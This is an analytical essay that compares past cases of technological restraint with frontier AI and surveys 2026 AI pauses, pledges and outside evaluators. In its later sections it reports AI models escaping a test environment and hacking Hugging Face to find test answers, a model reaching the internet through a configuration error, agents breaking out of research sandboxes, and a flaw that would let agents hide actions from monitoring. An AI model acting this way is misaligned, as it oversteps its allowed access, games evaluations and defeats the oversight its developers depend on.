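According to UNEP's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*, the 198 parties to the Montreal Protocol have phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances. Donors had paid nearly $5.1 billion into the treaty's fund by May 2023. The ozone layer recovers slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The 2026 ozone hole was the largest in ten years, but The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that researchers still expect recovery by the 2070s. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) attributes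 part of the delay to ozone-depleting chemicals that factories still use as raw materials.

At least one group of producers broke the ban on CFCs. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again soon afterwards. The breach took more than five years to expose, even though anyone with the right instruments can sample the air without permission.

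Participants disagree about why the negotiations succeeded. Diplomats credited a new environmental awareness, and DuPont credited the science. One of its officials told Congress that nobody had discussed money in the week of the 1988 decision. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had already made the commercial choice in 1986. Mostafa Tolba, then head of UNEP, thought the industry supported the treaty because its CFC patents had expired and it wanted to sell something more profitable. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study of the company, quotes him approvingly. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had played no part.

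Falkner emphasises that after 1987 governments had no research programmes of their own to replace CFCs, so they could tighten the treaty only as fast as companies found alternatives. Thirteen producers pooled their safety testing, and DuPont spent more than $45 million on substitutes in 1989 alone. DuPont's earlier behaviour suggests that the threat of regulation still mattered more, since the company had shelved much of this chemistry when the threat faded and revived it when the threat returned.

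The Montreal Protocol was a mixed success for DuPont. Instead of waiting for DuPont's new solvent, electronics companies switched to cleaning with water or to processes that needed no cleaning. Congress taxed windfall profits from the remaining CFCs and limited some of the replacements. Other replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and a 2016 amendment to the treaty requires countries to cut them by more than 80% over about thirty years.

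### Nuclear power in the United States

In 1973 American utilities ordered about 40 nuclear reactors, at several hundred million dollars each, and government forecasters expected the country to have a thousand by 2000. But utilities eventually cancelled about 120 of the roughly 250 reactors they had ordered, including every one ordered between 1974 and 1978, and after 1978 they ordered no more for about thirty years.

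In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had a way to dispose of the waste, but Congress never banned nuclear power. Federal regulators mostly added safety requirements, especially after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, and builders often had to redo finished work to meet them. The Congressional Budget Office later found that 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost an average of about three times their original estimates. Shoreham, a plant on Long Island, cost about $6 billion and never went into commercial operation, because state and local officials refused to approve an evacuation plan.

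Reactor makers and utilities defended nuclear power in public while the utilities were cancelling their orders. Electricity demand had been growing by about 7% a year, but it grew less than half as fast after the 1973 oil shock. High interest rates made slow projects ruinously expensive. In 1983 a group of public utilities in Washington State defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two reactors it had abandoned.

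Supporters of nuclear power usually blame regulation for the collapse, and its critics blame the economics. Orders had dried up before Three Mile Island, so the accident can't have started the decline, but the rules that followed made the unfinished plants far more expensive. France built more than 50 reactors over the same period by repeating a few designs under a state-owned utility, which suggests that high American costs weren't inevitable. It seems that falling demand ended the boom and regulation helped prevent another.

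The United States still gets nearly a fifth of its electricity from nuclear plants. Coal plants generated much of the electricity that the cancelled reactors would have supplied, and air pollution from coal has killed many more people than American nuclear power has. The restraint on nuclear power may also not last. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for twenty years from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island, largely because its AI data centres use so much electricity.

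### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Seed companies sold about $2 billion worth of genetically modified seed worldwide in 1999, mostly in the Americas. The European Union had already approved several modified crops, but it approved no more between October 1998 and May 2004. A group of member governments announced that they would block new approvals until the rules on labelling and tracing were stricter, though there was no formal ban.

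Companies were on both sides of this dispute. Monsanto, the leading American seed company, paid for an advertising campaign to win Europeans over, and American farmers complained of losing about $300 million a year in maize exports. British supermarkets competed to remove genetically modified ingredients from their own products. They had little to lose, because the new crops were cheaper for farmers to grow but gave shoppers no benefit they could taste or see.

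The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the European Union's freeze on approving genetically modified crops at the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the freeze had caused undue delay. By then approvals had resumed, and the ruling changed little on European farms. Since 2015 member states have been able to refuse to let farmers grow even approved crops, and 17 did so at the first opportunity. Farmers in the European Union grow only one modified crop, a type of maize, mostly in Spain, while farmers elsewhere plant modified crops on about 200 million hectares. BASF, a German chemical company, moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina in 2012.

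Europe limited the growing of genetically modified crops much more than their use. It imports tens of millions of tonnes of soya a year to feed animals, and most of it is genetically modified. An AI rule that stopped European companies from training a model but let them rent the same model from abroad would similarly limit AI development in Europe more than AI use.

The restraint is hard to attribute to actual harm, since major scientific reviews have found no evidence that approved modified foods are more dangerous than ordinary ones. Timing probably mattered, because modified soya reached European shops in 1996, the same year the British government admitted that people could catch a fatal brain disease from infected beef, after years of saying it was safe. The economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman suggest another explanation, which is that European chemical companies sold pesticides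 that the new crops would partly replace, so they had less reason than Monsanto to fight the restrictions. Both explanations could be true, and the second resembles DuPont's situation, in which a rule hurt the industry as a whole but did much less damage to some companies.

### Supersonic passenger aircraft

In the 1960s, governments expected supersonic airliners to replace ordinary ones on long routes. Britain and France developed Concorde, the Soviet Union built the Tu-144, and President Kennedy announced an American programme in 1963. Airlines reserved 122 of the aircraft Boeing planned for the American programme and took options on more than 70 Concordes.

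An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the American government tested public tolerance by producing more than 1,200 booms over Oklahoma City in six months. By the end, about a quarter of residents surveyed said they couldn't learn to live with the booms. Some scientists also feared that exhaust from a large fleet of supersonic aircraft would damage the ozone layer. In March 1971 Congress stopped funding Boeing's planned supersonic airliner, against the wishes of the company and its unions, and in 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civilian supersonic flight over land.

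Only 14 Concordes carried paying passengers, all for British Airways and Air France, and the last retired in 2003. The ban on overland flight removed many possible routes, but the aircraft was already a poor investment. On an Atlantic crossing it burned about as much fuel as a Boeing 747 but carried about a quarter as many people. Pan Am and TWA, the two most important American customers, gave up their options to buy it in January 1973, several months before the oil shock made fuel far more expensive.

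Governments could stop supersonic airliners easily because they were paying for them. Boeing wouldn't finish its aircraft with its own money after Congress refused to keep paying. Private investors provide most of the money for frontier AI, so a legislature can't stop it by cutting a budget. The restraint on supersonic flight also lasted only as long as governments wanted it. In June 2025, President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land, after an American start-up had flown a small supersonic test aircraft.

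### Encryption export limits

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon, and companies needed a licence to export it. In practice they could freely sell abroad only products with short keys, usually 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the 128-bit keys available to American customers had 2⁸⁸ times as many possibilities. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message from the 40-bit export version of Netscape, then the most popular web browser, in about eight days on borrowed computers.

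Homeland Security Newswire mentions the American effort to limit cryptography alongside Asilomar as an example of people trying to manage the risks of a new technology, but it is a better example of how such an effort fails. The government wanted its intelligence agencies and police to still be able to read messages, so in 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while officials kept a copy of each key. Hardly anyone outside the government bought it.

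Software companies fought the limits throughout the decade. One industry group claimed that they could cost American companies $60 billion a year in sales by 2000, though it had an incentive to exaggerate. The companies also had a strong argument that the limits had little effect, because foreign customers who wanted strong encryption could often buy it elsewhere. In a 1999 survey, researchers at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

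When the software industry opposed export controls on encryption, it had allies that AI companies might not have if they opposed a slowdown. Civil-liberties groups defended privacy, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the controls violated a mathematician's freedom of speech. More than half of the House of Representatives sponsored a bill to remove most of the controls. The Clinton administration gave way and lifted most of them in January 2000.

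The limits somewhat delayed the spread of strong encryption. Many people outside the United States used weak encryption for most of the 1990s, when the web was new and companies were choosing their standards. The limits also weakened security long afterward, because many websites still accepted the old export keys in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could exploit them.

Export limits on encryption failed mainly because nobody could stop the software from spreading. A programmer could copy it in seconds, and supporters of one program, PGP, legally exported its code by printing it in a book. A finished AI model can spread in the same way once someone publishes or steals it. Training a frontier model is easier to control because it requires a large data centre for months. The history of encryption is therefore strong evidence against rules that try to contain a model after its release,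 but much weaker evidence against limits on training.

### Fossil fuels

Oil sales alone exceeded $500 billion in 1990, and almost every other industry depended on oil. Exxon's scientists had been studying global warming since the late 1970s, and their forecasts proved accurate, but the company spent years publicly stressing the uncertainty. From 1989, Exxon and other large companies funded the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against limits on emissions.

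Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous climate change. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave rich countries binding targets that averaged about 5% below their 1990 emissions, and set none for China or India. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it, and the United States has left the agreement twice.

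Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels grew by two-thirds between 1990 and 2025, from about 23 billion tonnes to about 38 billion. They would probably have grown more without climate policy. Britain closed its last coal power station in 2024, and European emissions are well below their 1990 level. But worldwide fossil fuel use has not yet fallen, more than thirty years after governments agreed that climate change was a problem.

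Maxwell and Briscoe predicted much of this in 1997, when people were already describing the Montreal Protocol as a model for climate policy. They warned that the politics of climate policy would be far less favourable because the costs would fall heavily on particular industries while the benefits would be spread thinly. By UNEP's estimate, the Montreal Protocol did more to limit warming up to 2010 than the Kyoto Protocol was meant to, because CFCs are also greenhouse gases.

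Lobbying by oil companies certainly delayed action on climate change in the United States. It explains less about China and India, which burned more coal because they needed cheap electricity and had no better way to get it. Solar and wind power have since become cheap enough to compete, but in fast-growing economies they have often added to coal instead of replacing it.

### How frontier AI compares

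The table covers the commercial cases and the earlier ones on weapons and laboratory science. The entries are rough judgements, and a historian of any one case could reasonably dispute several of them.

| Case | Actors | Money at stake | Military value | Substitutes | Verification | Visible harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | A few laboratories | Very little | Low | Safer experiments | Fairly easy in a small field | None | Held for about seven months |
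| Biological weapons | A few states | Almost none | Doubtful | Nuclear weapons | Very hard | Mostly hidden | Wide ban, large Soviet breach |
| Nuclear tests | A few states | Little | Very high | Underground tests, then simulation | Good, except for small underground tests | Fallout | Less fallout, continued weapons work |
| Nuclear proliferation | Dozens of states | Little | Very high | Protection by allies | Fairly good | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Nine armed states |
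| Germline editing | Many laboratories and clinics | Little | None in the near term | Embryo screening | Hard | Little | One known breach |
| CFCs | A few large producers | $2.7 billion a year | Low | Good and more profitable | Good, but slow | Ozone hole | 99% phase-out |
| US nuclear power | Four main reactor makers, many utilities | Tens of billions | Low for power plants | Coal and gas | Easy | Three Mile Island | About 120 cancellations |
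| Modified crops in Europe | A few seed companies, many farmers | About $2 billion a year worldwide | None | Ordinary seed | Easy | None shown | Little grown, much imported |
| Supersonic airliners | Three programmes | Billions in planned sales | Low for airliners | Ordinary jets | Very easy | Sonic booms | 14 in airline service |
| Encryption exports | Many software makers | Up to $60 billion a year, by the industry's claim | High | Foreign products | Very hard | Little | Limits mostly lifted in 2000 |
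| Fossil fuels | Nearly every country | Hundreds of billions a year | High | Poor until recently | Fairly easy | Growing | Emissions up by two-thirds |
| Frontier AI | A few companies, mainly in two countries | More than $1 trillion committed | High | Today's models, in part | Visible data centres, less visible use | Some incidents | Undecided |

Of the factors in the table, good substitutes are the most consistently associated with success. People who gave up CFCs, nuclear reactors, genetically modified seed or Concorde could still have refrigeration, electricity, maize and flights to New York. An AI slowdown would share this advantage, because customers could keep using today's models. AI developers, however, are in a worse position than DuPont was, because they have no safer product to sell at five times the price.

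Some AI companies might still gain from regulation. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend looking for coalitions of "the green and the greedy", in which a company supports regulation because its rivals would be hurt more. A developer that had already paid for strong security and outside evaluation might want the law to require both of everyone. It would then be supporting safety standards, which would slow development only if they took time to meet.

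Restraint was also easier when there were few producers, and AI has few, at least for now. But the number of producers isn't the only factor, since non-proliferation has held fairly well among dozens of states.

More money is at stake in AI than in any of the past cases except fossil fuels, where restraint has mostly failed. The CFC market of 1988 would be worth about $7.5 billion a year in today's prices, less than half the revenue Anthropic reported for a single quarter of 2026. CFCs made up only about 2% of DuPont's sales, whereas frontier models are nearly the whole business of Anthropic and OpenAI. American utilities abandoned reactors on which they had already spent billions, but only after they stopped expecting to make the money back. A slump in AI profits might likewise do more to slow development than any argument about safety.

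Governments have rarely given up a technology they thought would win wars. The nuclear powers limited nuclear testing but kept their weapons, and air forces continued to fly supersonic aircraft after Congress cancelled a supersonic airliner. AI's military value therefore makes a slowdown less likely. Encryption is an unusual case because the security agencies wanted to limit it, and the software industry defeated those limits. If American security officials came to see frontier AI mainly as a danger, their support for a slowdown would help but might not be enough.

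Verification seems to help parties keep an agreement, but not to make them want one. Countries can estimate each other's fossil fuel use quite well and still burn it. The Biological Weapons Convention had no verification system, and the Soviet Union violated it for years. AI development is harder to verify than fossil fuel use but easier than biological weapons work, because large data centres are easier to see than the work inside them.

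Visible harm, such as the ozone hole and the fallout from nuclear tests, often started the political process. But genetically modified crops were restricted without visible harm, and the visible harm from fossil fuels has not been enough to restrain their use. AI has had some frightening incidents, including two that Homeland Security Newswire mentions, in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company and hijacked a public website. None has frightened the public as much as the ozone hole did. Waiting for something worse would be a poor plan, because the worst AI disasters might be sudden and irreversible, unlike ozone loss, which was gradual and largely reversible.

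Companies that expect a rule may change their investments before it applies. DuPont's customers began moving away from CFCs early because they doubted they could keep buying them, and one electronics manager recalled that "the writing was on the wall". Verfassungsblog reports that nobody in England built mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. A credible limit on training that was due to start in three years might therefore reduce orders for data centres now, though it might also make developers rush to train as much as possible before it began.

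The eleven past cases don't give a probability that AI will slow down. Even if each of the six features were a simple yes or no, there would be 64 possible combinations, far more than the number of cases. No past case shares AI's combination of vast private investment, high military value and a small number of producers. The cases also aren't independent, since most involve the same few governments in the same half-century, and researchers remember them because something notable happened. The success rate depends on what qualifies as restraint. It is 64% if seven of the eleven cases count as successes, but drops to 45% if two of those, nuclear power and supersonic airliners, were simply bad investments.

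## Attempts to slow AI from 2023 to 2026

Between March 2023 and November 2026, campaigners, employees and finally chief executives called for slower AI development. Some companies promised to stop development under certain conditions, and in 2026 a few of them delayed part of their work. These delays are better evidence of what developers will do while they compete, because signing a call for slower development requires little sacrifice and a company can rewrite a pledge.

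### Calls from outside the industry

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every important developer, and they asked governments to impose one if the companies didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

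No leading developer agreed to stop. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, which it later claimed beat GPT-4 on most tests. Musk registered his own AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter, and it released its first model in November. OpenAI came closest to complying, apparently by coincidence. Altman criticised the letter but said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time.

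The letter was a weak test of whether AI companies could coordinate a pause. Its organisers could not verify a pause and had no government backing, so a company that agreed to one would have had only its rivals' word that they had paused too.

Two months later Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. None of them had signed the letter calling for a pause. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, later said it had wanted to establish a consensus about the risks, whereas the Future of Life Institute's letter had called for a specific policy on a clear timetable.

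In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. More than 50,000 people soon signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected that it gave no details of how a moratorium would work. The writer Scott Alexander replied that a show of consensus motivates people to work out such details. Nine months later Ball signed the employees' petition, which asked for far less.

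### Calls from inside the industry

According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that the leading laboratories coordinate to slow or pause the training of frontier models, though with strict limits. Anthropic offered to do so itself only if every rival did the same, and Tech Trenches dismissed the offer as a pledge the company would never have to keep.

The subject became urgent the following month, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find answers to the test they were taking. On 28 July, employees of the frontier developers published the petition "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 of them signed. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance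 tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

The signatories did not ask any company to slow down at that moment. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause.

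The signatories included Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes their comments on the petition's website, which show that they agreed on little beyond its text. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to design the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in. Signing the petition is therefore poor evidence that someone would accept any particular rule.

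Amodei went further on 12 September, shortly after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning that AI threatened humanity. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", he proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed only to the outside evaluators. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer.

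Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would admit them too. He added that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Musk agreed that development had to slow down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists Google DeepMind and Musk's company, by then called SpaceXAI, as supporters of Amodei's call. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in September.

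In the second part of the essay, on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a power to hold back models whose safeguards lag behind their capabilities. He also disclosed Anthropic's own delays. The same day, OpenAI published a statement, signed by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, saying it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. OpenAI asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment, but Tech Trenches notes that it set no threshold, timetable or enforcement body.

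Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei's plan would depend entirely on an unsupervised regulator and that established companies would end up writing the rules. Freedom Bunker's hostile article *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) sets Amodei's warnings beside a September remark by Google's Logan Kilpatrick that his company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

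### Promises to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause in September 2023, when it adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised to stop training more powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Amodei hoped that competitors would copy the policy, and TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had since released similar ones. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including the five best-known American developers, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

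In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts. Its stated reason was that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without them. A player in an assurance game reasons this way when it doubts that the others will hold back. But Anthropic already had less cautious competitors when it made the promise in 2023. It may have underestimated how strong the competition would become, or it may have found the promise easy to keep only while it was unlikely to apply.

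A weaker commitment remains in the policy. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate history*, which imagines how the company would behave in a future emergency, quotes a duty to "delay AI development and deployment as needed". The duty ends when Anthropic has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or when it has used up its lead. A company two months ahead of its rivals would therefore have to delay by two months at most, and one with no lead would not have to delay at all. Since the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, the commitment could hardly require a long unilateral pause.

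OpenAI still had a promise of this kind in the summer of 2026. Its safety policy has a "critical" tier for the most dangerous models, and Nolan reports that OpenAI had pledged to pause development of models in that tier until it could build better controls. On 1 September OpenAI placed its new model, GPT-6 Astra, in that tier for its hacking abilities, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. OpenAI had already stopped some of Astra's training to strengthen its controls, as its *Path to Astra* describes. It can therefore claim to have kept its promise, although it decided for itself when the controls were good enough.

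### Promises to admit outside evaluators

Amodei and Altman both promised in September to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Evaluators can't slow development by themselves, but they could check whether a company had slowed down, and a coordinated slowdown would need someone to make those checks.

Anthropic has gone further towards keeping the promise. In October it said six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that customer data, legally privileged material and model designs remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. The company's other evaluators have less access.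 SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needed permission to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving feedback. Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. However, it agreed not to hide data merely because they were unfavourable.

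These agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz points out that they are short pilot projects without access to the company's internal chat, and that none of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo's team has four months and Transluce's has six weeks. Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI accused the company of retreating from Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the less demanding White House accord it signed in September.

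In a separate post, Mowshowitz explains part of the gap by noting that even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect, so real access is expensive and annoying. This matters for a slowdown because the information that best shows how fast a company is moving is often what it most wants to hide from rivals. In METR's earlier study of Anthropic's research, published on 5 November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He conceded that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

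### The delays of 2026

The table lists the known voluntary delays by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026. The last column shows who outside the company could confirm that the work had stopped, which is a harder question than whether anyone could examine the model.

| Date | Company | What stopped | What continued | How long | Trigger | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | Internal use and, from April, access for about 50 organisations | Four months | The model's hacking abilities | The public could see that it wasn't on sale, but not the original date |
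| Announced 7 August | OpenAI | Some work on Astra, and its release | Astra work that met stricter controls | Release began 3 September | Possible "critical" hacking abilities | OpenAI told the White House its plans |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Some frontier training | Smaller training runs, other research and products | Two weeks, and until 28 August for a large run | Hugging Face break-in | No known outside check |
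| Disclosed 31 August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Other training | Several weeks | Security and alignment concerns | No known outside check |
| Disclosed in September | Meta | Release of a Muse model | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Safety and security concerns | No known outside check |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Security tests with AI agents | 11 days | A research model reached the internet | No known outside check |
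| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on later models | Shelved | The model didn't reliably stay within its instructions | The public could see that it wasn't on sale |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller-scale research and product releases | At least six weeks | Security and alignment, with no incident | Only Anthropic, though its prospectus carries legal risk |
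| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Sale of existing models | Until it can detect misuse better | Possible misuse | The public can see what is on sale |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capability research | Safety and security work | 14 days per model | Recursive self-improvement | Nobody yet, as far as is known |

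The table omits government-imposed delays. According to Nolan, Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

Anthropic had planned to release Mythos in February, the month it dropped its promise to pause. In tests, the model found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. In April, the company gave access to twelve partners and roughly forty other organisations responsible for important software so they could fix flaws before criminals found them, according to AI Central's *The Zero-Day Monster*.

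Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons to hold Mythos back. iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, a Ukrainian account of a Bloomberg article, reports that the model was expensive to run and that the company could barely meet demand for its existing products. Withholding Mythos also made it harder for Chinese companies to train their own models on its answers (distillation). *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026) reports that Amodei later denied that distillation was a serious commercial threat and said he worried more that a copy would have the model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic could have had both commercial and safety motives, and a shortage of computing power would have made it easier to be careful.

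OpenAI's August pause covered only part of its work. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then examined each workload to decide whether it could resume. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company continued smaller-scale training, other research and product work. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. At the run rate OpenAI reached by November, $15 million is less than three hours of revenue, though the estimate excludes the cost of the delayed research.

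Anthropic did not join that pause. It said its guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that had made OpenAI stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it too had stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI's September pause covered more work and ended sooner. A research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company fixed these flaws before ending the pause. This is the clearest case of a pause leading to a specific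 safety improvement.

Outsiders could confirm only part of it. In October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that an earlier review of OpenAI's internal systems had found several other flaws, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

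Unlike OpenAI's pauses, Anthropic's postponement of pretraining did not follow an incident. Amodei said the company needed the time mainly to improve the new model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.

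As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Researchers can presumably keep using the previous model. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability research and what counts as exempt safety research, and that Amodei doesn't say whether anyone will log which jobs use the new model. Anthropic could address this fairly easily by having an embedded evaluator keep the log.

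### What rivals did meanwhile

Companies kept releasing models while their competitors held back. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and said the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an independent index of coding agents. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November. Google and OpenAI thus released new frontier models in November, the month for which Anthropic had originally scheduled its next pretraining run.

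Anthropic's delay probably didn't prompt the releases, because a company needs months to prepare a model and investors learned of the postponement only on 26 October. But the releases show that rivals who had supported Amodei's call in September didn't regard their support as a reason to wait.

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had a working version of Claude but chose not to release it, for fear of starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. Amodei later said, according to NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT*, that the delay probably gained the world a few months and probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. He told TIME that he suspected it was right to wait, though it was "not totally clear-cut".

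Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, after the postponement had begun. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured by Anthropic's version of a broad index of benchmark scores. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the company's own use of AI. The Indian Express reports that the models behind the acceleration were unreleased internal models, and that Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October.

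A company that withheld some models from the public was using other unreleased models to work faster than ever while its chief executive called for a slower pace. Benchmark scores may exaggerate the acceleration, since they measure well-specified tasks, and METR thought the evidence from staff was very hard to interpret. But this is still strong evidence that delaying releases doesn't necessarily slow development.

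### Restraint or publicity

Tech Trenches makes the strongest case for scepticism about the pretraining delay, arguing that it is impossible to verify, requires little sacrifice from Anthropic and makes good publicity.

The sceptics are mostly right that outsiders can't verify the delays, especially those in training. But a delay can be real even if outsiders can't verify it, as Tech Trenches concedes about the one in Anthropic's prospectus. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny when it gave the dates of its pauses. California sued it in November over the Hugging Face incident and other alleged losses of control, and the state's lawyers can use the lawsuit to demand internal records. Inventing pauses would have been a foolish risk for either company.

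Companies also gave up little by delaying, though some delays set them back more than others. Amodei estimates that Anthropic probably lost much of its lead over rivals by holding back Mythos for four months. TIME judged that delaying the first Claude may have cost the company billions of dollars. Both were release delays, which do the least to slow the frontier. The pauses in training, which could have slowed it more, lasted between 11 days and about six weeks, and much of the research continued during them. Companies seem to have been more willing to give up sales than to stop learning how to build better models. That would be reasonable for a developer that feared misuse of its products more than the speed of progress, but Amodei and Altman say they fear both.

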